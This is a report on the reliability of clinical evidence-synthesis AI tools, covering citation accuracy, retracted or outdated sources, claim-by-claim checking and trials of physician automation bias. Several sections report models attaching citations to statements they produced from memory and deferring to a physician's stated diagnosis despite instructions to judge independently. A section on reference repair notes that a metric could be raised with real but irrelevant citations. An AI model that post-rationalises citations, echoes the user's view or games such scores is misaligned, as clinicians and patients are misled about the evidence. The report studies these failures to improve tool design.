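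Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured all three figures on recent models. They gave fourteen models 222 invented clinical questions, with relevant sections from four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model had to follow every claim with a word-for-word quotation from the guidelines. Software checked whether the quotation appeared there, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. The last column below shows what the same judge found when it looked for the missing evidence in the sections the model had been given.

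| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by it | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, quotations fully supported 44.1% of the claims that had a quotation but only 24.9% of all claims. Leaving out claims without quotations therefore nearly doubles the score.

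Across all fourteen models, the judge found that only two of more than 7,000 claims contradicted their quotations, so the low figures for Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 are not error rates. When a quotation did not fully support a claim, the model had usually quoted too little. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation covered the drug, dose and purpose but not the 12 weeks. A doctor would still have to look up when to start, a detail she might get wrong from memory.

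More serious distortions were less common. The judge found that 40 of Claude Opus 5's claims stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did, and 9 covered a wider group of patients. Most of the models improved when asked to quote support for every point of a claim, but a gap remained.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of the judge's verdicts and agreed closely with them. The test was fairly easy because the team wrote the questions from the guidelines and so knew the answers were there. The guidelines often don't contain an answer to real questions.

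Small rates of unsupported statements add up across an answer, just as small error rates do. If each statement has a 95% chance of being supported by its source, independently of the others, a ten-statement answer will be fully supported about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For 90% of such answers to be fully supported, each statement would need about a 99% chance of being supported.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that statements fail independently. 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported when it used web search. If those failures were independent, only about 3% of ten-statement answers would be fully supported, but just over half of its responses were. Some of those responses may have been short, but unsupported statements probably also cluster in the same answers. A vendor should therefore count fully supported answers directly instead of calculating the figure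 from the support rate for single statements.

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reviewed 157 studies of retrieval-based tools in health care, and 116 (73.9%) reported no check of whether the evidence supported the output.

Models also leave sources out when a case doesn't resemble an exam question. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, gave ten models, including OpenEvidence, both guideline questions and real laboratory reports from Chinese patients. Every model answered at least 97% of the guideline questions correctly. On the laboratory reports, the models earned an average of 16.5% of the points for stating the rule that applied and naming a source for it, and the best model earned 34.4%.

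### Citations added after the fact

A model can also answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. In their terms, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if the document was also retrieved and influenced what the model wrote. A correct citation can look the same on screen whether or not it is faithful.

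To measure how often a model cites a document it did not use, Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model built for retrieval, pasted them into a different document and asked the question again. The pasted words should not change the citations of a model that cites what it has used. But when Command R+ repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

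Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control in which they pasted nothing. The control exposed a flaw in the version that gave 55%. The first answer already cited the document, so the model was likely to cite it again regardless of what they pasted into it. They still found the effect in the version with relevant but uncited documents, but at rates much lower than 57%: between 9.1% and 14.8% on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on other web pages.

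In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the article was still available.

This test measures how easily matching words trigger a citation. It doesn't show what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful, because ordinary documents don't contain pasted fragments of the answer. Still, the result is consistent with *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), which swapped parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal computation between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, and seemed to be made in parallel with the answer rather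 than based on it. If clinical tools work the same way, they could cite a passage simply because it mentions thiazides.

Training a model to answer correctly may not make it cite sources more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited much more faithfully, though the experiment could have missed changes of less than about seven percentage points.

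Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used a more direct test. They changed a fact, usually a date, in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original fact must have answered from memory. The six small open models tested did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result, and larger models did it more often than smaller ones in the same family. When the new date was only two to five years from the true one, the rates were 4.6% and 8.5% for the two models tested. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to their other claims.

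When a passage supports a statement, a doctor often need not care whether the model drew the statement from the passage or from memory, because the passage is good evidence either way. The difference matters when the evidence changes. If a vendor replaces an old guideline with a new one that lowers a treatment threshold, a model that answers from memory may give the old threshold and cite the new guideline. The date experiment imitates this situation and suggests that updating the collection will not update every answer.

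A vendor can test for the problem by changing a dose or a threshold in a private copy of a guideline and counting how often the tool still gives the old number. The published tests used general-knowledge questions and small models, so their rates may not apply to a clinical product.

### Outdated, retracted and outweighed sources

A quotation can be genuine and fully support a statement but still be too outdated for a doctor to rely on. Zhang and colleagues note that a model could earn full marks on their test by quoting an outdated recommendation. Their collection contained a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. A tool using the same collection might quote the 2019 advice on statins word for word, and checking whether the citation supports the statement would not detect the problem.

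For guidelines, *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* recommends the issuing organisation's current publication. Software can do this if it stores the issuer, topic and edition with each document and ranks the latest edition first. It should keep older editions for questions about how the advice has changed, but label them as older. Age alone is a poor filter, because a large trial from 2005 may still be the best evidence on a question.

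A retraction is a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. If a journal retracted the invented thiazide trial, the statement about 2 in 1,000 people would still match the passage it cites. A tool that stores its own copies of papers will keep quoting retracted ones unless it checks for notices. It should check when it adds a paper, regularly afterwards, and ideally again whenever an answer cites the paper. It also needs to distinguish a retraction from a correction, which may affect only one table, and from an expression of concern, which means the journal has unresolved doubts.

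Retracting a trial also affects any meta-analysis that includes it, even if the meta-analysis carries no notice itself. In the earlier example, five trials together showed between 54 and 6 fewer events per 1,000 people on a drug. If journals retracted two of them, the remaining three would give a range from 62 fewer to about 2 more, so the drug might do nothing. The meta-analysis of all five could still stay in print unchanged. When a tool has the list of trials in a meta-analysis, it should therefore check whether any have been retracted. Otherwise, it should tell the doctor that it checked only the meta-analysis.

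A source can also be sound and current but weaker than another. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists study design, date, population and the authority of the institution as criteria for judging a source. A practical test is to compare each cited study with the others the tool retrieved on the same outcome. If a statement cites only an observational study and the search also returned a large trial, the tool should cite the trial or explain why it did not.

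Sometimes a paper contains better evidence than the result a tool cites from it. For example, a tool could cite the 47% reduction in heart attacks from the ARRIVE trial and leave out the trial's main result.

### Checking an answer statement by statement

The usual remedy is to check each claim separately before the doctor sees the answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that ordinary retrieval doesn't validate, trace or correct individual claims in a long response.

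The software first splits the answer into separate claims. The sentence about aspirin in pregnancy contains at least two, one about offering 81 mg to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia and one about starting at 12 weeks. Checking them separately shows that only the 12-week start lacks a source, whereas checking the whole sentence would give "partially supported" without identifying what to fix. Splitting can go too far, as in Wallat and colleagues' example of a citation attached to the single word "novel", where nobody can tell what the source is supposed to confirm. Each claim should keep its patient group, comparison and time span, so that the software doesn't check "aspirin prevented 10 events" without the calcium score of 400.

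Next, the software attaches a passage to each claim. If the model types out the quotation, a simple text search can check whether the words appear in the source. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, but only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's did. It is safer for the model to output only the passage's identification number and for the software to copy the text.

When a claim has several sources, the extraction prompt in *Med-V1* (2026) repeats the claim once for each citation, which exposes references that contribute nothing. However, a claim that combines two passages would fail if checked against each one separately. A doctor reviewed 50 combined claims for *Evidotes* (2026), a tool that answers health posts with research, and found that individual quotations directly supported 43. The doctor also judged the syntheses that drew on several sources to be medically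 accurate, although no single quotation could confirm them. Software should therefore check a claim against all its passages together, then look for any passage it could drop.

In the third step, a checker that sees only the claim and its passages, not the rest of the answer, judges how well the passages support the claim. A yes-or-no verdict is too crude. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* uses six verdicts: directly supported, supported with qualification, extrapolatory, contradicted, not addressed, and source unavailable. It is useful to separate the last two because they need different responses. If the claim is about potassium and the passage doesn't mention it, a new search is needed, whereas an inaccessible paper requires a subscription.

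The choice of checker matters because trained models can miss unsupported claims that a plain text search would catch. Abbas and colleagues tested four small models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. None could tell claims made from memory apart from claims based on the passages, even though the altered passages gave a different date. For one model, the checker on average rated the claims from memory as better supported. Yet the cited passage contained the stated date for 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages and for none of the 35 that came from memory. Designers should therefore have the tool search the cited passage for every dose, date and percentage, except figures that it has calculated or converted.

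Large language models are better at checking whether a source supports a claim. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), GPT-5.5's verdicts matched those of physicians on 91.3% of 300 cited claims. Most disagreements involved one-step inferences. For instance, one source advised against a drug when eGFR, a measure of kidney function, was below 30, and the claim was that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needed no change of dose. Physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. The stricter reading is defensible in the eGFR example, because the source leaves open whether a smaller dose is needed somewhere between 30 and 72. For such inferences, "extrapolatory" would be a more useful verdict than "supported" or "unsupported".

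When a tool makes few unsupported statements, even a good checker's flags are often wrong. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsupported statements and correctly passes 90% of supported ones. If 50 of 1,000 statements (5%) are unsupported, it flags 45 of them but also 95 of the 950 supported ones, so only 32% of its 140 flags are right. If 22% of statements were unsupported, roughly the share for GPT-5-mini in the guideline test, 72% of the flags would be right.

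Deleting every flagged statement would leave 860, of which only 5 would be unsupported, reducing the share of unsupported statements from 5% to 0.6%. But it would also remove 95 supported statements, any of which might be the warning about bleeding. The first response to a flag should therefore be to try to repair the statement.

The software can look for a better passage in the documents the model has already read. This raised Claude Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. If it finds none, it can cut the unsupported detail or weaken the wording to match the source. It should delete the claim only if these steps fail, and if the claim concerned a harm, it should tell the doctor that it found no source. Deletion rules can easily be too strict. One version of EviSearch, a system described below, removed every value that its checker couldn't reproduce, and 53% of those values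 were correct.

Repairing a citation is risky because searching for a passage that agrees with a finished sentence is post-rationalisation. The tool should search just as hard for passages that contradict the claim and show any it finds. It must also check that the new source supports the claim. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a preprint on AI-written medical papers, reports that a step for verifying and repairing references raised one system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. A reviewer objected that the score showed only that the replacement references existed, not that they were relevant to the claims. On such a measure, a tool could score highly by replacing invented papers with real but irrelevant ones.

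### What a link should carry

Once a statement has passed these checks, the link should give the doctor enough information to repeat them quickly. Checking is slow without this help. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, people took 10 to 60 minutes per review to evaluate and fact-check answers from language models, most of which gave no citations.

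| Item | What to show | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The exact words, with the page or table, and enough text around them to show who was studied | A search through a 12-page paper for one number |
| Date and version | Publication date, guideline edition, and whether the text is a preprint or the final paper | Reliance on a replaced recommendation |
| Study type | For example, "randomised trial, 1,000 people" or "model based on one cohort" | Equal trust in a trial and an opinion piece |
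| Retraction status | Any retraction, correction or expression of concern, and the date of the last check | Reliance on a withdrawn result |
| Access | Free, subscription only, or abstract only, and which of these the tool itself read | A dead end at a payment page |

Philip and Kurian describe how OpenEvidence began with free US government material and later licensed journal content. A licence lets the tool read a paper that the doctor may not be able to open because of a paywall. In that case, the tool should display the supporting passage, as far as the licence allows, and link to the paper through the hospital's library. If the tool read only the abstract, it must disclose this, because abstracts often leave out harms and details of the participants.

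For the potassium statement, a click might open the following (the trial and all its details are invented):

For example, a tool might state that 2 of the 1,000 people taking thiazides in one trial had a potassium below 2.5 mmol/L. With the statement, it would show the supporting passage from page 6 of the results, "Potassium fell below 2.5 mmol/L in two participants", and note that the trial excluded people over 70. It would identify the source as the final published version of a randomised trial, dated March 2019, and show that a check that day found no retraction or correction. It would also show that the full paper requires a subscription and that the tool read the full text.

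This patient is 71, so the line about people over 70 matters most, and a link to the top of the paper would probably not have led the doctor to it. Whether busy clinicians open such links and whether there is any legal duty to disclose sources are separate problems.

### Statements that no single passage contains

Some statements have no passage to link to, because the tool worked them out. For example, the aspirin answer's figure of about 10 fewer events per 1,000 people comes from dividing 1,000 by 97, the review's number needed to treat. The link should show the 97 and the division. Two research systems for cancer trials demonstrate how to display this kind of working.

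Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) designed *EviSearch* for people who compile systematic reviews. It reads a trial report and fills in a table of 133 columns, such as survival or side effects in each group. One software agent extracts values from the whole paper, including images of its pages, and another retrieves and uses only the pages it needs. A third extracts its own values before it sees the other two sets, then chooses among all three. A verifier then reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with the chosen value. This order makes the verifier less likely to approve a number just because it appears on the page, when it might belong to a different time point or group.

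Each value in the table is listed with a page number, a quotation, and a note of whether it came from the paper's text, a table or a figure. Clicking on the value opens the paper with it highlighted or, for a calculated value, the numbers used to calculate it.

EviSearch was 91.70% accurate on prostate cancer trials, slightly below the 92.27% its retrieval agent achieved alone. The components added to that agent therefore improved traceability but not accuracy. The verifier reproduced 98.9% of the values, noticeably more than the share that were correct. Part of the difference comes from cells the system wrongly left blank, an error that checking a cited page cannot reveal.

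EviSearch sends a human reviewer the cells where its agents disagree or its verifier couldn't confirm the value. These cells made up 15.6% of the table, and 27% of them contained an error, which is the measured equivalent of the 32% calculated above. If the reviewer corrected all of these errors, accuracy would rise to 95.22%. This checking is reasonable for someone building a table that others will use for years, but a doctor between patients doesn't have time to check flagged items when about three in four are correct.

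FD-SCoPE, a system built by Roy Choudhury and colleagues, answers questions about an existing table of cancer trials. A doctor might ask which lung cancer trials used a certain class of drug, even though the table lists only drug names. The software writes a database query to select the trials, then writes a rule for deriving the class from the name. It shows the query, the selected trials and the rule, so the doctor can see whether a wrong answer came from the selection or the rule.

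About one in ten of the records it selected for such questions did not belong. The list is on screen, so the doctor can spot a wrongly included trial and ignore it.

FD-SCoPE turns corrections into rules that it applies to later questions. In a test with simulated corrections, this raised its score for derived values on new questions from 77.9% to 84.9%. But on 17 questions about one group of drugs, it applied a rule it had learned for a neighbouring group, and the score fell from 100% to 5.9%. An expert could have caught the mistake because the rule was visible, and the researchers consider expert approval of new rules essential.

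Both systems depend on a fixed set of columns, which an open-ended question, such as one about a 71-year-old's potassium, does not have. A general tool could still apply the same principle to the numbers in its answers by storing each calculation and its inputs with the statement.

Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose going further by keeping a tamper-evident log of each question, the evidence retrieved and the steps to the answer. The design has no prototype yet, and the log would hold sensitive details about patients. But if a journal retracted a paper, a vendor could use the log to find every answer that relied on it and warn the clinicians who received them.

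## Keeping the decision with the clinician

A doctor may accept a wrong answer even when every statement links to its source, because she trusts the tool or has no time to check the sources. Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the doctor follows wrong advice. For example, she stops looking for the cause of a potassium of 2.4 because the tool listed the thiazide as the cause. In an error of omission, she misses something because the tool did not mention it. For example, if an answer lists vomiting as another possible cause but leaves out low magnesium, she may not order the magnesium test she would otherwise have ordered, even though everything in the answer is true.

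Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed automation in aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention (summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). On their account, busy people stop watching whatever is usually right. If so, clinicians may check a tool less as it improves, and reminders to be careful will have a limited effect.

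### Trials of deliberately wrong advice

The best-known trial with a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary references. Half the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

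Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the flawed group still received correct advice in three of its six cases. If the whole difference came from the other three cases, it was about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice could be around 40 points.

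However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. Part of the difference therefore comes from help that the other physicians did not get, and the trial can't show whether those physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

A simulated study of 223 health professionals suggests that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but this figure probably refers to odds, because probability cannot increase tenfold if more than 10% of decisions were already accurate.

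Expertise only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Few clinical tools are wrong 30% of the time, and reading an image differs from reading a cited summary. But the experienced radiologists were working in their own field, whereas most questions that surgeons and anesthesiologists ask OpenEvidence are outside their field.

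### When most of the advice is right

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to everyday use of an evidence-synthesis tool. The researchers built CORA, which uses an open-weight model to answer dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question unaided, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

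Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with CORA. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered without CORA, so some of the gain may come from taking a second look at the question.

Citations that seemed to support CORA's answer helped physicians when the answer was right and did harm when it was wrong. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, physicians switched to CORA's answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34.0% if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 34.8% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support CORA's, and 92.0% if none did.

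That last figure comes from 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't assign the citations at random, so the convincing passages may have accompanied the harder questions. The figure is still a warning for anyone who regards citations as the main safeguard, because these physicians had just read the passages and judged them one by one, which is more than most users will do. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that makes the answer correct.

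In practice, physicians may be more independent than these experiments imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared physicians' notes written with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell them apart, which suggests that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. However, physicians could still follow a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot while writing their own notes.

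### Weighing the gains against the losses

Suppose right advice adds 10 percentage points to a doctor's accuracy and wrong advice costs 30 (invented figures). If the tool is right with probability p, the average change is

10p − 30(1 − p)

which is zero when p = 30/40, or 75%. The tool improves decisions on average only if it is right more often than that. At 90%, the average gain is 6 points. In 1,000 decisions, right advice adds 90 correct decisions and wrong advice removes 30, for a net gain of 60. A report of "6 points more accurate" hides the 30 patients who would have been better off if their doctor had never opened the tool.

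The counts in Chanda and colleagues' study allow the same calculation with real data. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians' accuracy rose by about 16 points in those decisions and fell by about 18 points in the other 92, so the break-even point is about 53%, well below CORA's accuracy. Even if each reversal of a right answer did three times as much harm as a correction did good, the 110 corrections would outweigh the 23 reversals (110 against 69).

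The break-even point depends on the doctor and the question as well as the tool. A surgeon who would otherwise guess at a heart drug has little accuracy to lose, so even a mediocre tool may help her on average. Right advice adds little for a cardiologist who already knows the answer, but wrong advice can make her much less accurate. A vendor that publishes one overall figure should therefore also report how often users changed a right answer to a wrong one, by specialty if possible.

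### How often clinicians open the sources

No published study seems to report how often clinicians open the sources that a tool such as OpenEvidence cites. This is a serious gap, because vendors' disclaimers rely on users to verify the answers.

The nearest figure for how often clinicians open sources comes from an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues with members of the public. Participants who saw no uncertainty display clicked on links for just over half of the questions. Clinicians might open fewer sources because they have less time, or more because they have a patient to protect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI answer as it becomes harder to check. This is a good reason to show the supporting passage beside the statement instead of behind a link.

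A buyer should ask vendors for the share of answers for which users opened at least one source, with separate figures for treatment questions, and for how long the source stayed open. Vendors could easily measure this from their own records. A low share would show that the instruction to verify has little effect in practice, but a high share would not prove that people were checking, since physicians in the CORA study read every passage and were still misled.

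### Asking the clinician to commit first

One way to protect a doctor's judgement is to have her record a view before she sees the tool's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of slowing people down in a 2021 experiment with 199 participants. The three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. Vendors who compete for users therefore have a reason to avoid them.

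*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of work for 70 US physicians diagnosing written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. The software also offered both groups a comparison of the physician's view with the AI's.

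Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85%, while those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing it. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant. But on final diagnoses and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher, which was significant.

This is a poor result for the clinician-first design, but the trial's conditions favoured following the AI. The AI scored 87% alone, and the researchers did not insert any errors. Answering first should help mainly when the AI's advice is wrong, and even then it doesn't prevent all harm. After the physicians who answered first saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

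Answering first also took longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds. For a doctor with 39.5 questions a month, that would add about an hour a month. But those were full diagnostic cases, and typing "probably the thiazide" before a quick search takes a few seconds.

### Having the tool critique the clinician's view

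A tool can also start from the doctor's view and respond to it, but it may agree too readily. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's diagnoses with the physicians' in 58 cases. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it answered without seeing the physician's view, and in 48% when it had that view, even though its instructions were to analyse the case independently. A doctor who receives this kind of agreement may think that a second reader has confirmed her diagnosis.

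Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the doctor's view out of the first step. The software would search and draft an answer from the question alone, then compare that draft with the doctor's view in a separate step. Suppose the doctor with the potassium question writes that the thiazide is the cause, and that she plans to stop it and repeat the test in a week. The critique could be:

> The sources agree that thiazides lower potassium. But in one trial only 2 of 1,000 people taking them had a level below 2.5, so another cause is worth looking for. Your plan does not mention magnesium, vomiting or other medicines. A potassium of 2.4 usually needs urgent treatment, and your plan does not include any.

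The last two sentences address errors of omission, which a direct answer to her original question would not have caught.

AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study, reports that the developers designed the tool with clinicians to issue alerts only when needed. In one example from the study, a red signal led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

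Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a generative AI decision support tool in a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, the mid-level practitioners who provide much of Kenya's primary care (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). According to epocrates, a medical reference service, blinded reviewers found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans with the tool. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without it, which was not a significant difference.

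The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. If the two groups were equal in size, the range of plausible effects runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more, and it widens once the analysis allows for patients sharing a clinician. A reduction of 0.4 points would cut failures by a fifth.

A critique that appears only when the tool finds a problem causes little irritation and takes almost no time when the tool and the clinician agree. But clinicians may read a green signal as approval. A tool that missed the low magnesium would show green, and the doctor might then be less likely to think of it. "No conflict found with the guidelines searched" would be a safer label than a green light.

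### Giving evidence or options before a conclusion

The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues favoured evidence for every option over a single recommendation. A trial with physicians suggests the opposite. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. An AI system gave them either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

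The advice was often poor. Always following the single recommendation would have led to the best choice in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw it made the best choice in 56.3%, compared with 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid, and 47.1% without AI. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that any format is better than working without AI.

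Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar but better treatment. Some wrote that the recommendation made them think harder about the patient. Physicians who were shown options to consider picked one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without AI. The increase was about the same for good and poor advice. One participant found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

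Even so, the single recommendation caused some over-reliance. Physicians chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and again the quality of the advice made no clear difference.

Le and colleagues showed people the evidence for and against each option, whereas the system in the sepsis experiment chose its options by predicted risk of death and did not summarise published studies. A list of options may therefore be worse than a recommendation unless each option comes with evidence that distinguishes it from the others.

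### Requiring a reason or a second check

A tool can also prompt the doctor for a reason before she acts on an answer about a high-risk choice, such as stopping an anticoagulant. None of the trials above tested this, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. If each reason takes 30 seconds, giving one for all 39.5 monthly questions would take about 20 minutes a month, and most of the reasons would be worthless. Giving one for one question in ten would take about two minutes.

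The form should ask for a reason whether the doctor follows the tool or rejects it, because agreeing is easier if only rejection requires a reason. It should also ask for a fact about the patient, since "clinical judgement" could be given as the reason for any decision.

The remaining option is a second reader. A pharmacist or colleague can check a few dangerous decisions, but not the answers to millions of questions a week. Software can check more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint from Qazi's group, gave 72 trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from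 three language models of different families.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the loss in the group's first trial, although the models and participants were different. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The cues still had better results than the uncertainty displays described in the section on confidence, perhaps because the rating came from models other than the one that wrote the advice. But models from different families can share a mistake, especially if they rely on the same outdated guideline.

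For routine questions, a second check by software is the easiest of these designs to justify, because it adds no work for the clinician unless it finds a problem. The critique suits decisions about a particular patient, as long as the software generates its own answer first. The evidence doesn't yet support requiring clinicians to answer before every search.

### Loss of skill

A doctor can overrule a tool only if she still knows enough to recognise a mistake, and skills fade without practice. The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced endoscopists at Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. In colonoscopies done without AI, the endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.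 The result also may not apply to evidence synthesis, because spotting a polyp is a different skill from judging whether a trial applies to a patient.

The skills most at risk from an evidence-synthesis tool are framing a question, finding studies and judging their quality. Nobody seems to have measured whether these skills decline with use of the tool. They could improve, because a doctor who reads cited passages several times a day may see more research than one who rarely has time to search. Whether they do probably depends on whether the doctor reads the passages or only the answer.

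Trainees may never learn a skill that the tool performs for them. They also accept wrong AI output more often than experienced clinicians, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites experimental evidence that structured support improves trainees' immediate performance but may reduce how many hypotheses they generate themselves. Many of the warnings in that paper come from opinion pieces and surveys, so the size of the risk is unknown.

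The precautions are easy enough to adopt without waiting for better evidence. A training programme could require residents to write down their own list of diagnoses before a search, and to work through some cases without the tool. Spending an extra 92 seconds on a case is easier to justify for a trainee, who is partly there to learn, than for a specialist with a full clinic. A course on AI is no substitute for these precautions, because the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had taken one.

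### The case against human review

Everything so far assumes that a clinician's review improves decisions. Emanuel and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that generative AI already matches or outperforms physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing according to guidelines. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, they expect human corrections to make the results worse. The gap will widen if physicians also lose skills.

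The strongest evidence summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People and AI working together improved results when the people were better than the model, and worsened them when the model was better. People also often reject good advice from software, and experts do so most.

Several trials in this section compared physicians with the model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial of ordinary access to GPT-4, made the same comparison.

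| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
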